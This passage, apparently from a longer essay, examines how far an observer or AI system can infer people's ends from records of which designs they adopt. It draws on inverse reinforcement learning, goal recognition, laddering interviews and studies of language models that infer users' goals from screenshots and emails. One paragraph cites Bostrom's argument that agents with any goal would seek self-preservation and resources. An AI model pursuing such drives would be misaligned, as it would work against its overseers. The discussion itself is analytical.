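A switch to louder pumps would be more informative than no switch. If the team switches, quiet was probably a means to better recordings. If it keeps buying quiet pumps, quiet probably wasn't only a means to better recordings, but it may still be a means to something else, such as a rested crew. The team may also be buying out of habit, or may not have realised that pump noise no longer affects the recordings.

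### A release that skips the tests

The same idea distinguishes two of the developers. Ines cares only about the release, which gives her 10, while Uma gets 4.5 when the tests pass and 5 at release. The usual route is worth 9 to each of them.

Now suppose the project lets developers release immediately, without running the tests. Releasing immediately is worth 10 to Ines and testing first is worth 9, so she skips the tests. If a release is worth 5 to Uma however it comes about, she keeps running them, because testing first is worth 9 to her. If both choose carefully, this one decision is enough to tell them apart.

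Other changes also work. Suppose that either developer could leave for another job worth 6 straight away:

| Circumstances | Usual route, for Ines | Usual route, for Uma | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 9 | 9 | Nobody |
| Managers cancel half of all releases after the tests pass | 4.5 | 6.75 | Ines |
| Both grow impatient, and a later step counts for only 50% | 5 | 7 | Ines |

Tom, whose rewards are Ines's after potential shaping, would also skip the tests. A direct release never goes through "tests pass", the only state with a potential, so his reward is the full 10. As Skalse and colleagues note, potential shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment, so no change of this kind can distinguish Tom from Ines.

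It is doubtful that Tom and Ines want different things. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that someone's rewards should count as identified once the only differences left unresolved are ones that never affect behaviour in any task. By that standard, Tom's and Ines's rewards are equivalent.

### What a second setting adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out when observations from two settings are enough. They assume that a person plans ahead and makes logit-style mistakes, and that rewards depend only on the situation and the action. The observer knows how often the person takes each action, what each action leads to, how much the person discounts the future and how large the mistakes tend to be. In a single setting, the rewards then have the form

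R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, λ measures the size of the mistakes, v(s) is the value of situation s, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the situations that may follow. The observer can choose v freely, and each choice gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed behaviour.

With n situations and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find, but the observed probabilities supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values of the n situations.

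A second setting with the same rewards gives a second equation of this form, with its own unknown values. The rewards in the two equations must match for every situation and action, which gives nk equations for 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the settings differ suitably in what actions lead to or in how people discount the future, at most one reward function fits both, apart from a constant added to every reward.

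"Suitably" means that every rival account of where the rewards lie has to fail in at least one of the two settings. The change must therefore alter, in enough different ways, what people's options lead to or how much they care about later results. We would learn nothing about Ines and Uma from a new company logo. Economists use a similar idea to measure how people discount the future. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) relies on variables that change what comes later without changing how good the present option is in itself. Cancelling releases after the tests is such a change, but making the tests more tedious isn't, because that also changes what it is like to run them.

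*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows how to check the requirement by calculation. The equations from both settings form one matrix, and the rewards are identifiable up to a constant exactly when its rank, the number of independent equations, is 2n − 1. Two settings were enough in all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 situations and five actions. They were also enough on a grid of 100 squares where a random step replaced the agent's chosen move 40% of the time in one setting and 20% in the other.

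An experiment with a simulated robot illustrates why the separation matters. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers disabled two legs of a four-legged "ant" after training. One learning method's reward had absorbed the effects of the original body, and its ant failed completely. Another method was designed to split what it learned into a reward and a shaping term, and its ant could use the reward to develop a new crawling gait. That split is guaranteed only when each action's outcome is certain and the reward depends only on the state.

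### Where the method runs out

The settings have to differ enough to produce a detectable difference in choices. Suppose Ines and Uma choose between the usual route and the job worth 6 according to the logit model with β = 1. If managers cancel half of all releases, Ines keeps to the usual route 18% of the time and Uma 68%, so a handful of decisions will distinguish them. If managers cancel 1% of releases, both keep to it about 95% of the time, and the difference of 0.2 percentage points would take tens of thousands of decisions to detect. Errors in the observer's knowledge of what actions lead to also make the two harder to tell apart. Rolland and colleagues show that the larger those errors could be, the further the equations must be from failing their rank test.

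Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the situation, such as the weather, changes in a way that nobody's actions affect, observers can't fully identify the rewards however many settings there are. Someone who gets extra pleasure from calm days makes the same choices as someone who doesn't, because neither can make a day calm.

Ambiguity about ends often doesn't matter for predicting behaviour. On a grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues found that observing experts under four different wind patterns was enough to work out the best behaviour under any other pattern, although the rewards remained ambiguous. But the ambiguity matters to anyone looking for ultimate ends. A biologist on the pump team may care above all that the whales survive. If no choice of pump affects their survival, no series of changes will reveal that concern in the record.

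Prior knowledge can fill some of these gaps. In a model of a company deciding how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates, Rolland and colleagues found that the rewards could not be identified in general. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could recover the weights exactly. But this method requires the observer to know in advance what a company might care about.

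The method also depends on what a reward can depend on. If it may depend on how an action turns out, a record from one setting may say almost nothing about another, as a theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows. Suppose a pump fails on 1% of trips, and the record establishes that a trip has an average reward of 10. All three of these accounts fit:

| Reward if the pump works | Reward if it fails | Average at 1% failures | Average at 2% failures |
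|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | −980 | 10 | 0 |

Nobody would believe the middle account, but the reason is what we know about people and pumps, not anything in the record.

### Choosing the tests or waiting for them

Amin and colleagues study an observer who sees the same person do many tasks. The person brings the same intrinsic rewards to each task, such as a concern for health or for keeping the law, and each task adds a known reward of its own. If the observer can choose the tasks, they can identify the intrinsic rewards quickly. To find out how much Uma cares about passing tests, the observer could offer her a bonus for skipping them, then lower it if she accepts or raise it if she declines. Each answer halves the range of possible values. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven well-designed tasks are enough to measure the reward of every situation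 to within 0.01.

If someone else chooses the tasks, the guarantee is weaker. In this version an AI acts on the person's behalf, and the person shows it what to do whenever it does noticeably badly. Amin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of corrections the AI will need, and this limit grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown rewards. But the AI may never learn what those rewards are, because if the tasks are all alike, it soon stops making mistakes and gets no more corrections to learn from.

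An adoption record is more like this second case, because the pump team decides what to ask for. The design system has some control over which designs the team sees, and could offer an unusually quiet and expensive pump to see how the team responds, but it can't move the microphones.

### Assumptions that adoption records strain

All these results assume that people want the same things in both settings. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a method for identifying rewards that change over time. Its simulated agent explores a grid until it becomes thirsty, then heads for water. An observer who assumed constant rewards would look for something in the grid to explain the change. If people's ends develop as they work, as Dewey thought, the pump team's record may contain many such changes. Pooling the records of several teams also requires assuming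 that different people want the same things.

When people have more than two options in each situation, there are more equations than unknowns, so if their ends change between settings, often no reward function will fit both. The observer then knows that some assumption has failed, but not which one.

The observer also has to know what changed. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert adapt as circumstances vary, and point to finance, where circumstances vary constantly. Some of those circumstances, such as prices and interest rates, are published. But a log of the pumps a team adopted doesn't record where the team keeps its microphones, so an observer with only the log wouldn't know if they had been moved.

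Mistaken beliefs can also hide the difference between means and ends. If Ines hasn't heard that the project now allows direct releases, she will keep running the tests, just as Uma does. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. They also describe a study that inferred beliefs from a known goal. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game they are serving, so researchers could treat the reward as known and infer what the servers believed about where to aim.

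Observers can sometimes learn both what people want and what they believe, but they need more than ordinary choices. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) sets out a procedure in which people first choose between options whose results don't depend on any unknown fact, which shows what they want. They then compare uncertain options with lotteries that have known odds of the best and worst results, which shows what they believe. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that decisions can in principle reveal even mistaken beliefs, given a specific model of how people choose. Choices are also harder to interpret when people have just started using an AI system, because they are still finding out how good its work is, and their early rejections may reflect caution that later disappears.

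Fixing the reward of one option in advance can remove the need for a second setting, but Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. They describe a study of people reading serial fiction, which assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of 0 and no later consequences. This was enough to separate enjoyment of the current chapter from hopes for the next. For adoption records, the obvious option to fix is rejection, but its value depends on what the team does instead.

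### Preferences or mistakes

Even perfect knowledge of the circumstances is not enough to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function together with a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, which is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the rewards and produce that behaviour regardless.

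All of these accounts therefore fit the pump team equally well:

- It wants good recordings at a low price and chooses sensibly.
- It wants bad recordings at a high price and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- It wants nothing and buys pumps by reflex.
- At every moment it wants to do exactly what it is doing, and nothing else.

New circumstances don't help separate means from ends, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. When the microphones move, the sensible team and the team that gets everything backwards both switch to cheap pumps.

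The usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Adding little more than two minus signs turns a program for the sensible account into one for the backwards account. Adding a few lines that work out what the sensible team would do and then discard its reasons produces the reflex account. So the programs for the absurd accounts are at most slightly longer than the program for the sensible one.

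They conjecture that the reflex account is actually shorter, because a realistic account has to include many details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The comparison depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct account is a single character.

One reply is that the theorem allows for planners nobody would take seriously. We can rule out the backwards team by assuming that people usually get closer to what they want by trying. Armstrong and Mindermann more or less agree, concluding that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they can't get from observation alone. They also point out that people often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so people must already share such assumptions. A few of these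 assumptions, combined with plenty of data, might be enough.

Asking the team doesn't avoid the problem, because their answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. But inferring task criteria requires only modest assumptions. If we assume that the owner of the audio library meant the request, we can conclude that merging the faulty code was a mistake. It is harder to check whether a quiet boat was a mistaken way to pursue someone's ultimate end, so inferences about remote ends depend more heavily on what the observer already believes about people.

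### Tastes and technology

Economists faced a similar problem when they stopped treating purchases as ends in themselves. Gary Becker, in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965), described households as small factories that combine goods with their own time to produce what they want, such as a meal. A family that starts buying ready-made dinners may like home cooking as much as ever. Perhaps its wages have risen, so an hour of cooking now costs more in lost pay. Becker could explain the change in purchases without assuming that tastes had changed.

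To do this reliably, one has to work out what each final product costs the household. In *The Relevance of the Household Production Function* (1975), Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter objected that this cost may depend on taste. Someone who enjoys cooking gets both a meal and an enjoyable hour, so the meal costs them less than it costs someone who hates cooking, even if both have the same wages and the same kitchen. Uma is like the person who enjoys cooking, because running the tests gives her both a release and something she wants anyway.

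The pump team is also a household in Becker's sense, because it buys pumps to get a quiet cabin. Suppose it has been choosing the Standard pump over the cheaper, louder Basic one. The shipyard then insulates the pump room so well that the crew hears only the sea, whichever pump is running, so the team switches to Basic. It will now pay less to remove a decibel of pump noise, though it would still pay as much as before for a quiet cabin.

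A design system that records only pumps and decisions registers a shift in acceptances from Standard to Basic. It can respond well by offering cheaper pumps, but the shift could come from a budget cut, a new captain who doesn't mind noise, or a team that has got used to it. Rawat and Rust give a formula for how far the unknowns outnumber the independent observations when an observer doesn't know what actions lead to. With 25 situations and four actions in each, there are 2,576 unknowns and only 75 independent observations.

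The system can better separate means from ends when the change happens within its subject. Suppose engineers have always preferred thick pump casings, but start accepting thin ones made of a stronger alloy when it becomes available. A system that knows about metals can conclude that they wanted thickness for strength. It can trace means to ends as far as it knows about the relevant changes. It will treat the last goal it finds within its subject, such as low noise, as an end.

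A user can extend that knowledge with a single sentence. If the team's next request mentions the insulated pump room, the system can infer that low pump noise was a means to a quiet cabin. Learning why the team wanted a quiet cabin would take a different change, one that affects whether a quiet cabin is still useful.

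## What a long series of adoptions reveals about plans and ends

The pump team may go for months without a change in circumstances that helps separate means from ends. A long record can still narrow down what the team is doing, because the steps of a plan have to fit together. Many plans need a corrosion-resistant pump, but far fewer also need a quiet one, a long cable winch and bunks for twelve.

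### Goal recognition step by step

In goal recognition, an observer usually starts with a list of goals the agent might have and a probability for each. The observer works out how well the agent's actions so far fit an efficient plan for each goal, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeats this as new actions come in. A "goal" here is whatever the plan is supposed to bring about, such as a finished research vessel, and needn't be an ultimate end.

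Judging the fit is the hard part, since there may be countless ways to reach each goal. Many methods compare the actions with a library of plans that somebody has to supply. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, used a planner instead, which is a program that searches for a cheap sequence of actions leading to a goal. For each goal G, the planner looks for the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference is

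Δ(G) = cost of reaching G with O − cost of reaching G without O,

and the probability of the observed actions, given the goal, is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ(G))).

This is the logit model with two options, acting as observed or not. If the observed actions are an efficient way towards G, Δ is negative and the probability is above one half.

In one of their examples, someone takes a slightly roundabout route across a grid towards one of six places. The first six steps make the whole trip about 0.8 longer than the shortest route if the walker is heading for place C, and about 3.2 longer if the walker is heading for place A. With β = 1, the steps are about 7.5 times as likely for C as for A. The route isn't the shortest way to any of the six places, so a method that required perfect efficiency would have ruled them all out.

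The formula gives more weight to goals that require a step than to goals that only allow it. Suppose the walker can't move diagonally and starts by going up. A destination straight up becomes more likely than one that is up and to the left, because someone heading for the second could just as well have started by going left.

A longer record of actions leaves fewer likely goals. Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on a task in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With an exact planner, the true word was always among the most likely ones, but with only 10% of the actions as input, six words tied for first place on average. With half the actions, about two words tied, and with all of them, a single word nearly always came first.

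The method compares only the best plan of each kind, so it ignores how many plans are equally good. If four plans reach a goal at equal cost and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a 50% chance, when 25% would make more sense. The method also requires the observer to know where the agent started, what each action costs and what it leads to.

### The pump example in numbers

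Suppose an analyst thinks the pumps are equally likely to be for farm irrigation, a research vessel or a patrol boat. The team adopts a corrosion-resistant design and then a quiet one:

| | Farm irrigation | Research vessel | Patrol boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of adopting a corrosion-resistant design | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability after that choice | 14% | 43% | 43% |
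| Chance of adopting a quiet design | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability after both choices | 8% | 46% | 46% |

To get the last row, the analyst multiplies each starting probability by the two chances below it and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. This assumes that the two choices are independent once we know what the pumps are for.

The chances could come from the cost formula. With β = 1 and costs in thousands of dollars, a 0.4 chance of choosing a quiet pump means that it costs the farm about $400 more than the best alternative. A 0.8 chance means that a quiet pump saves the boat's owners about $1,400, perhaps because a loud one would need insulation.

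Two choices have nearly ruled out the farm but haven't helped distinguish between the two boats. Suppose the team makes five more choices, each twice as likely for either boat as for a farm. The farm drops to about 0.3% and each boat rises to just under 50%. The boats would stay equally probable after any number of further choices that are equally likely for both, so this is another ambiguity that more data of the same kind can't remove.

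The result also depends on what is on the list. An analyst who hasn't thought of public aquariums will be 92% sure that the pumps are for a boat. If the analyst had included aquariums, and the choices for an aquarium matched those for a boat, each of the three would have a probability of about 32% and the farm 5%.

### How long a goal can stay hidden

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a way to work out in advance how long this sort of tie can last. Its measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the largest number of steps an efficient agent can take before its path reveals its goal. In one example, an airport hall has a single entrance, with domestic gates on one side and international gates on the other. Passengers can walk straight ahead for four steps and still be on a shortest route to either side, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

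The worst-case distinctiveness is the length of the longest opening sequence of steps that an optimal plan for one goal shares with an optimal plan for a different goal.

A shipyard that builds both kinds of boat might start each with the same hull, engines, pumps and cabins. The plans diverge when one crew fits a winch for microphones and the other a gun mount. Anyone watching the whole yard will eventually find out which boat is which. But an adoption record that contains only the pumps ends before that point, so the goal can stay hidden throughout. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* extends the measure to such cases by counting the steps an agent can take before the observed part of its path reveals the goal. It also proposes adding sensors where they help most, which in the shipyard would be the deck.

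Ultimate ends are even harder to identify. Suppose one biologist wants a research vessel to understand whales and another wants one to become a professor. Their optimal plans may be the same until the boat is finished and the data are in. The worst-case distinctiveness of these two ends is then at least as long as the entire sequence of actions the design system can observe.

Keren and colleagues also asked how to make goals show earlier. In the airport, a single barrier cuts the figure from 4 to 0 without lengthening anybody's shortest route. Across four kinds of planning problem, their better method found such an improvement in between 9% and 47% of cases, depending on the kind. A general marine pump that suits every buyer makes their goals show later. Its supplier could make them show earlier by replacing it with two equally good models, one certified for navies and one for civilian ships,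 so that the first purchase would show which kind of ship the buyer was equipping.

The original measure assumes that agents never take a wasteful step, that each action has only one possible outcome and that the observer sees everything. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) drops the first assumption. The measure also ignores habits, because it describes the worst case. If both routes through the hall are equally short but international passengers usually keep to the right, an attentive guard can make a good guess long before the fourth step.

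### How slight differences add up

The most a single choice can reveal is small, but small amounts of evidence add up over a long record. Suppose research teams accept 55% of the designs they see and patrol teams accept 50%. Each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of a research team by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. If the team really is a research team, the average gain per choice, on a logarithmic scale, is

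0.55 ln(1.1) + 0.45 ln(0.9) ≈ 0.005 nats.

(A nat is a unit of information like the bit, but with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

A thousand independent choices add up to about 5 nats, and e⁵ is about 150, so an observer who began with even odds would typically end with odds of about 150 to 1. But only about two thirds of such records would give odds between 6 to 1 and 3,500 to 1, and about 6% would point to a patrol team.

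The evidence from each choice grows roughly with the square of the difference from 50%. If research teams accepted 51% instead of 55%, each choice would yield about 0.0002 nats, and it would take about 25,000 choices to reach the same odds.

A record of a thousand decisions often contains far fewer than a thousand independent ones. A team that approves one valve for 40 places on a boat has made one choice, though the log may list 40. One engineer's dislike of a manufacturer can account for a month of rejections. Suppose the thousand choices come in 20 batches of 50, and the correlation between choices in a batch is 0.1. By the usual formula for clustered samples, they are equivalent to about 170 independent choices (1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.1)). The typical odds are then a little over 2 to 1, but an observer who overlooks the batches will calculate 150 to 1.

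Batches make the evidence weaker, but a mistake about the acceptance rates can make it support the wrong conclusion. If the supplier cuts its prices and patrol teams start to accept 55%, an observer who still expects 50% from them will become increasingly certain that a patrol team does research. A five-point difference between two ends could also easily be hidden by larger differences that have nothing to do with ends. In the software records that Qi and colleagues studied, acceptance rates differed by about 50 points between the projects most and least willing to take AI agents' code.

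An observer can avoid some of this by comparing choices within the same team. An observer who doesn't know how readily the team accepts designs in general can still learn from which ones it accepts, for example whether it accepts pumps more often when they can withstand shock.

### Means that are useful for almost everything

Some choices reveal almost nothing about ends, however many we observe. In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and improving their technology. He was writing about artificial agents, but money also helps people with almost any purpose, so learning that someone wants money rules out very few of the ends they might have.

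Much of what people adopt from AI systems is weak evidence about their ends. Nearly everyone who runs a program wants it to stop crashing, so people are about equally likely to merge a bug fix whatever their ends, and by Bayes' rule the merge barely changes the probabilities of those ends. Remote ends are even harder to infer because people pursue so many of them through money, working software and a good reputation, so two people who want quite different things from life may need exactly the same things from a coding tool.

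One reply is that useful features can occur in unusual combinations. Suppose 30% of pump buyers want a quiet pump, 20% want resistance to salt water, 10% want battery power and 5% want no magnetic parts. If these wishes were independent, only 3 buyers in 10,000 would want all four. The combination suggests a ship that mustn't disturb a magnetic field. That might be a survey ship measuring the Earth's field or a minehunter trying not to set off a magnetic mine, so even with a combination this rare, the analyst could be unable to tell whether the buyer is a scientific team or a navy.

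Costly choices can separate the two. Suppose the team pays $3,000 extra for a mounting that survives explosions. Researchers and farmers gain nothing from it, so with β = 1 the cost formula gives them a 5% chance of buying it. A navy that went without it would have to spend $2,000 more than that on other protection, so its chance of buying the mounting is 88%. In the pump example, this one purchase raises the probability of a patrol boat from 46% to 94%. It separates the two boats as well as nearly 600 of the slight choices above.

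The point at which adoption stops is also informative. A team fitting out one boat stops after six pumps, while a dealer keeps ordering. If the team pays for quieter pumps down to 45 decibels and then stops, an analyst can ask why. The sea may drown out anything quieter in the recordings, or the crew may be able to sleep at that level. But the team may also have run out of money, and a log of adoptions would probably look the same.

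These replies work best for plans. The mounting shows that somebody expects explosions, but not whether the admiral who ordered it cares about the country or about a promotion. There is an exception when people go beyond what their plan needs. If the team keeps installing quieter pumps after the microphones can no longer pick them up and nobody on board can hear the difference, someone may just love a quiet machine. That would be a sign of an ultimate end, unless the team was acting out of habit or by mistake.

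### Asking why

Market researchers have a more direct way to get from a product to an end. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes the laddering interview. The interviewer first finds a difference between products that matters to the customer, often by showing three products and asking how two of them are alike and different from the third. The interviewer then asks "Why is that important to you?" and repeats the question for each answer. The answers are supposed to lead from the product's attributes to their consequences, and then to the customer's personal values.

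One woman preferred flavoured crisps because their strong flavour made her eat fewer of them. Eating fewer kept her from getting fat and gave her a better figure, which mattered for her self-esteem. A record of her purchases would have suggested that she liked strong flavours, but hardly that she was buying crisps she would eat less of.

When customers get stuck, the interviewer can ask why they don't do the opposite. A man who bought small bottles "out of habit" said, when asked why he didn't buy large ones, that he couldn't finish a large one before it got warm and would have to throw the rest away. This bothered him because he was in charge of the family budget. Reynolds and Gutman report that an interview typically takes 60 to 75 minutes. About three quarters of people produce two or three ladders, and about a quarter can't get beyond one.

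Reynolds and Gutman use invented data about wine coolers to show how to analyse the answers. Of the 17 ladders that start from a high price and reach a value, seven end in accomplishment, five in self-esteem and five in belonging. Someone who knew only that a customer had chosen an expensive cooler could guess accomplishment and be right 41% of the time. Guessing belonging, the most common value overall, would be right 34% of the time without knowing what the customer chose. If real data look anything like this, product choices are a poor guide to values, and most of the information about values comes from the answers.

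The answers may not give people's real reasons. One man said that he liked a satisfying drink after work because he enjoyed it. By Anscombe's standard the questions could have ended there, since he had said what was desirable about it. The interviewer pressed on until he mentioned talking to his wife in the evening, and the ladder ended in "good family life". That may be a deeper reason, or it may be what people come up with when someone keeps asking. Reynolds and Gutman themselves warn against relying on self-reports, because other analyses had found that people are not very good at recognising which considerations best explain their preferences.

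### Language models that infer users' goals

Since 2025, several research groups have used language models to analyze what computer users do and infer what they want. Their data include emails, messages and searches, so they are much richer than an adoption record, but these studies are the nearest thing to a test of how much a capable observer can infer.

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that turns such material into statements about the user, each with a confidence score. For every new observation, the system proposes statements, retrieves related ones from its memory and revises them. In the first test, 18 people let it read their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its statements. They marked 76% as accurate, including all those with the highest confidence. In the second test, the system watched five people's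 screens for five days, and the figure was 79%.

Most of these statements were not inferences about ends. They included where people worked and what they were researching, and one participant wondered what was so special about them. A stripped-down version that looked at each email separately, with no memory, was 74% accurate, so a long record hardly improved accuracy. It did more for the confidence scores, whose average squared error fell from 0.36 to 0.17 when the system could search its whole memory instead of only its recent statements. In the screen test the error was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, mainly because the system was underconfident.

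*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to infer people's motives. It groups each day's observations into insights, then looks for patterns across days. Nine people let it record their screens for at least four days, then rated its statements and those of Shaikh and colleagues' system on scales from −3 to 3. For revealing "who I am, not just what I do", the new system's statements averaged 1.17 and the older system's −0.37. For accuracy, the new system averaged 1.30 and the older one 1.72, a difference that could be due to chance.

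In a later test of the same system, one student found several of its conclusions wrong because it had observed her only during spring break. The holiday affected what she did on all three days, so the observations weren't independent and confirmed each other much less than they seemed to.

Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, went further and tried to infer long-term life goals. Their system, Tempo, groups a week of screenshots into actions, activities and finally "strivings", such as raising a family in a stable home. Fourteen people took part, with a median of about 1,500 screenshots each.

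The researchers compared versions of the system on the same observations. For a student developing a game, the simplest version inferred that he was polishing the feel of the game by testing it repeatedly. A version that built the hierarchy of activities inferred that he wanted to create interactive story worlds. The full version inferred that he was trying to establish a professional identity outside his studies. These inferences correspond fairly well to a task criterion, a plan and something closer to an end. But the full version also had his answers to 12 questions about his roles, stresses and priorities, so its inference didn't rest on the screenshots alone.

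Across all participants, the share of strivings rated as accurate was almost the same with the self-descriptions (80%) as without them (79%), but the share rated as reflecting people's priorities rose from 73% to 87% when they were included. Sapkota and colleagues argue that more data or better models can't always settle why someone does something, so they let users correct the result. One participant thought the system would also need to know about his life before he owned the laptop.

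All of these accuracy figures depend on people's judgments of statements about themselves. Sapkota and colleagues noticed that some participants accepted flattering strivings without checking the evidence, and they mentioned the Barnum effect, people's tendency to see themselves in vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone. Being watched also changed what some participants did. One worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp, so the system may partly have inferred the goals they wanted to appear to have.

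Planning puzzles avoid this problem because the experimenters know the true goal. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) asked several open language models to name all of a person's hidden goals from the person's plan, with varying success. An answer counted as correct only if it included every goal and no others.

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave models a list of candidate goals, about 14 on average, and between 10% and 100% of an agent's actions. They compared the models with a conventional program that uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include, as every patrol boat in the shipyard needs its gun mount. The program prefers the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already in the record. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those ranked joint first:

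| | 10% of actions | 50% of actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |

The scores in the first column overstate how well the language models did, because they often named four or five goals at once, while the landmark program usually named one. The last column shows which systems made use of the record of actions. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, nearly matched the landmark program, and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best model at the time of the tests, did much better with all the actions than with half of them.

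Every observer in these studies started with a lot of prior knowledge. The landmark program had a full description of what each action does and a list of possible goals that included the right one. The language models that monitored people's screens had learned from human writing what students worry about and why people move house. This knowledge makes it possible to guess at ends from little evidence, but it can also outweigh the evidence. GPT-4o did no better with an agent's complete plan than with a tenth of it, and Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it stuck to its prior assumptions about which goals were likely, however many actions it was given.

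## Whether restricting the domain keeps the inference shallow

A domain-restricted AI starts without the knowledge of people that lets a language model guess at a student's ends from a week of screenshots. The argument that it would learn only task criteria from an adoption record has three premises:

- People's ends affect what they adopt only through task criteria. A navy and a research institute both judge a pump by its noise, price and resistance to corrosion.
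- The system has no concepts for ends, because its developers kept out the material it could have learned them from.
- It can predict which outputs people will adopt without any such concepts.

If so, the system would learn that the pump team likes quiet pumps, and nothing about whales or patrols.

### The bottleneck between ends and adoptions

Let E be the team's end, C its criteria and Y its decisions about a fixed series of offers. If ends act only through criteria, then someone who already knows C learns nothing more about Y from being told E. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then sets two limits on the mutual information between the end and the decisions:

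I(E;Y) ≤ I(C;Y) and I(E;Y) ≤ I(E;C).

The decisions can't reveal more about the end than they reveal about the criteria, or more than the criteria themselves would reveal. The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that C and Y together carry about E:

I(E;C) + I(E;Y | C) = I(E;Y) + I(E;C | Y).

The premise makes the second term on the left zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative, so I(E;Y) is at most I(E;C). Swapping E and Y gives the other limit.

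Some examples show how much the second limit can vary. In each case the ends are equally likely and the record can be as long as we like:

| Possible ends | Information needed to identify the end | Most that the decisions can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Research or patrol, with identical criteria | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Research or patrol, where 80% of research teams and 20% of patrol teams put quiet before price | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
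| Research or irrigation, with distinct criteria | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Eight ends that share two sets of criteria, four ends to each | 3 bits | 1 bit |

These limits exist because the criteria of different ends overlap. They would be the same for a pump system, a general-purpose chatbot or a person if the observer had only the decisions to go on. Keeping human writing out of a system's training therefore does not lower them.

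Restricting an AI to a narrow subject can make people's deeper ends harder to infer. A system that designs only pumps gets no record of which teams order a gun mount, and the narrower the subject, the more people with different ends judge designs by the same criteria. But this effect comes from what the record covers, so a developer could also get it by giving a general-purpose AI only the pump log.

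A record of purely technical decisions can still reveal a lot about the people who made them. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a model to recognise chess players by their moves. Its input was the board before and after each move, plus a few details such as castling rights, with no text. The model learned to turn games into vectors that were more similar for games by the same player than for games by different players. Given 100 games by each candidate and 100 by an unknown player, it picked the right player from thousands 98% of the time.

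Singling out one player from 2,000 takes about 11 bits, so the moves must carry at least roughly that much information about who made them. Some of it is in the openings, which many players repeat from memory. But a playing style isn't an end, and identifying a player doesn't show whether they play for prize money or for company. The moves reveal a lot about the player because players differ a lot in how they choose moves. Similarly, how much pump orders reveal about ends depends on how much teams with different ends differ in what they want from a pump.

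### Information that bypasses the criteria

Real adoption records contain more than decisions. They also contain requests, file names, comments and dates, any of which can depend on the end directly. Let S stand for all this extra material. If the criteria and S together account for the decisions, the limit becomes

I(E;Y,S) ≤ I(E;C) + I(E;S | C).

When research and patrol teams have identical criteria, the first term on the right is zero. The second term can still be a full bit, for example if every patrol team puts the word "patrol" in its file names.

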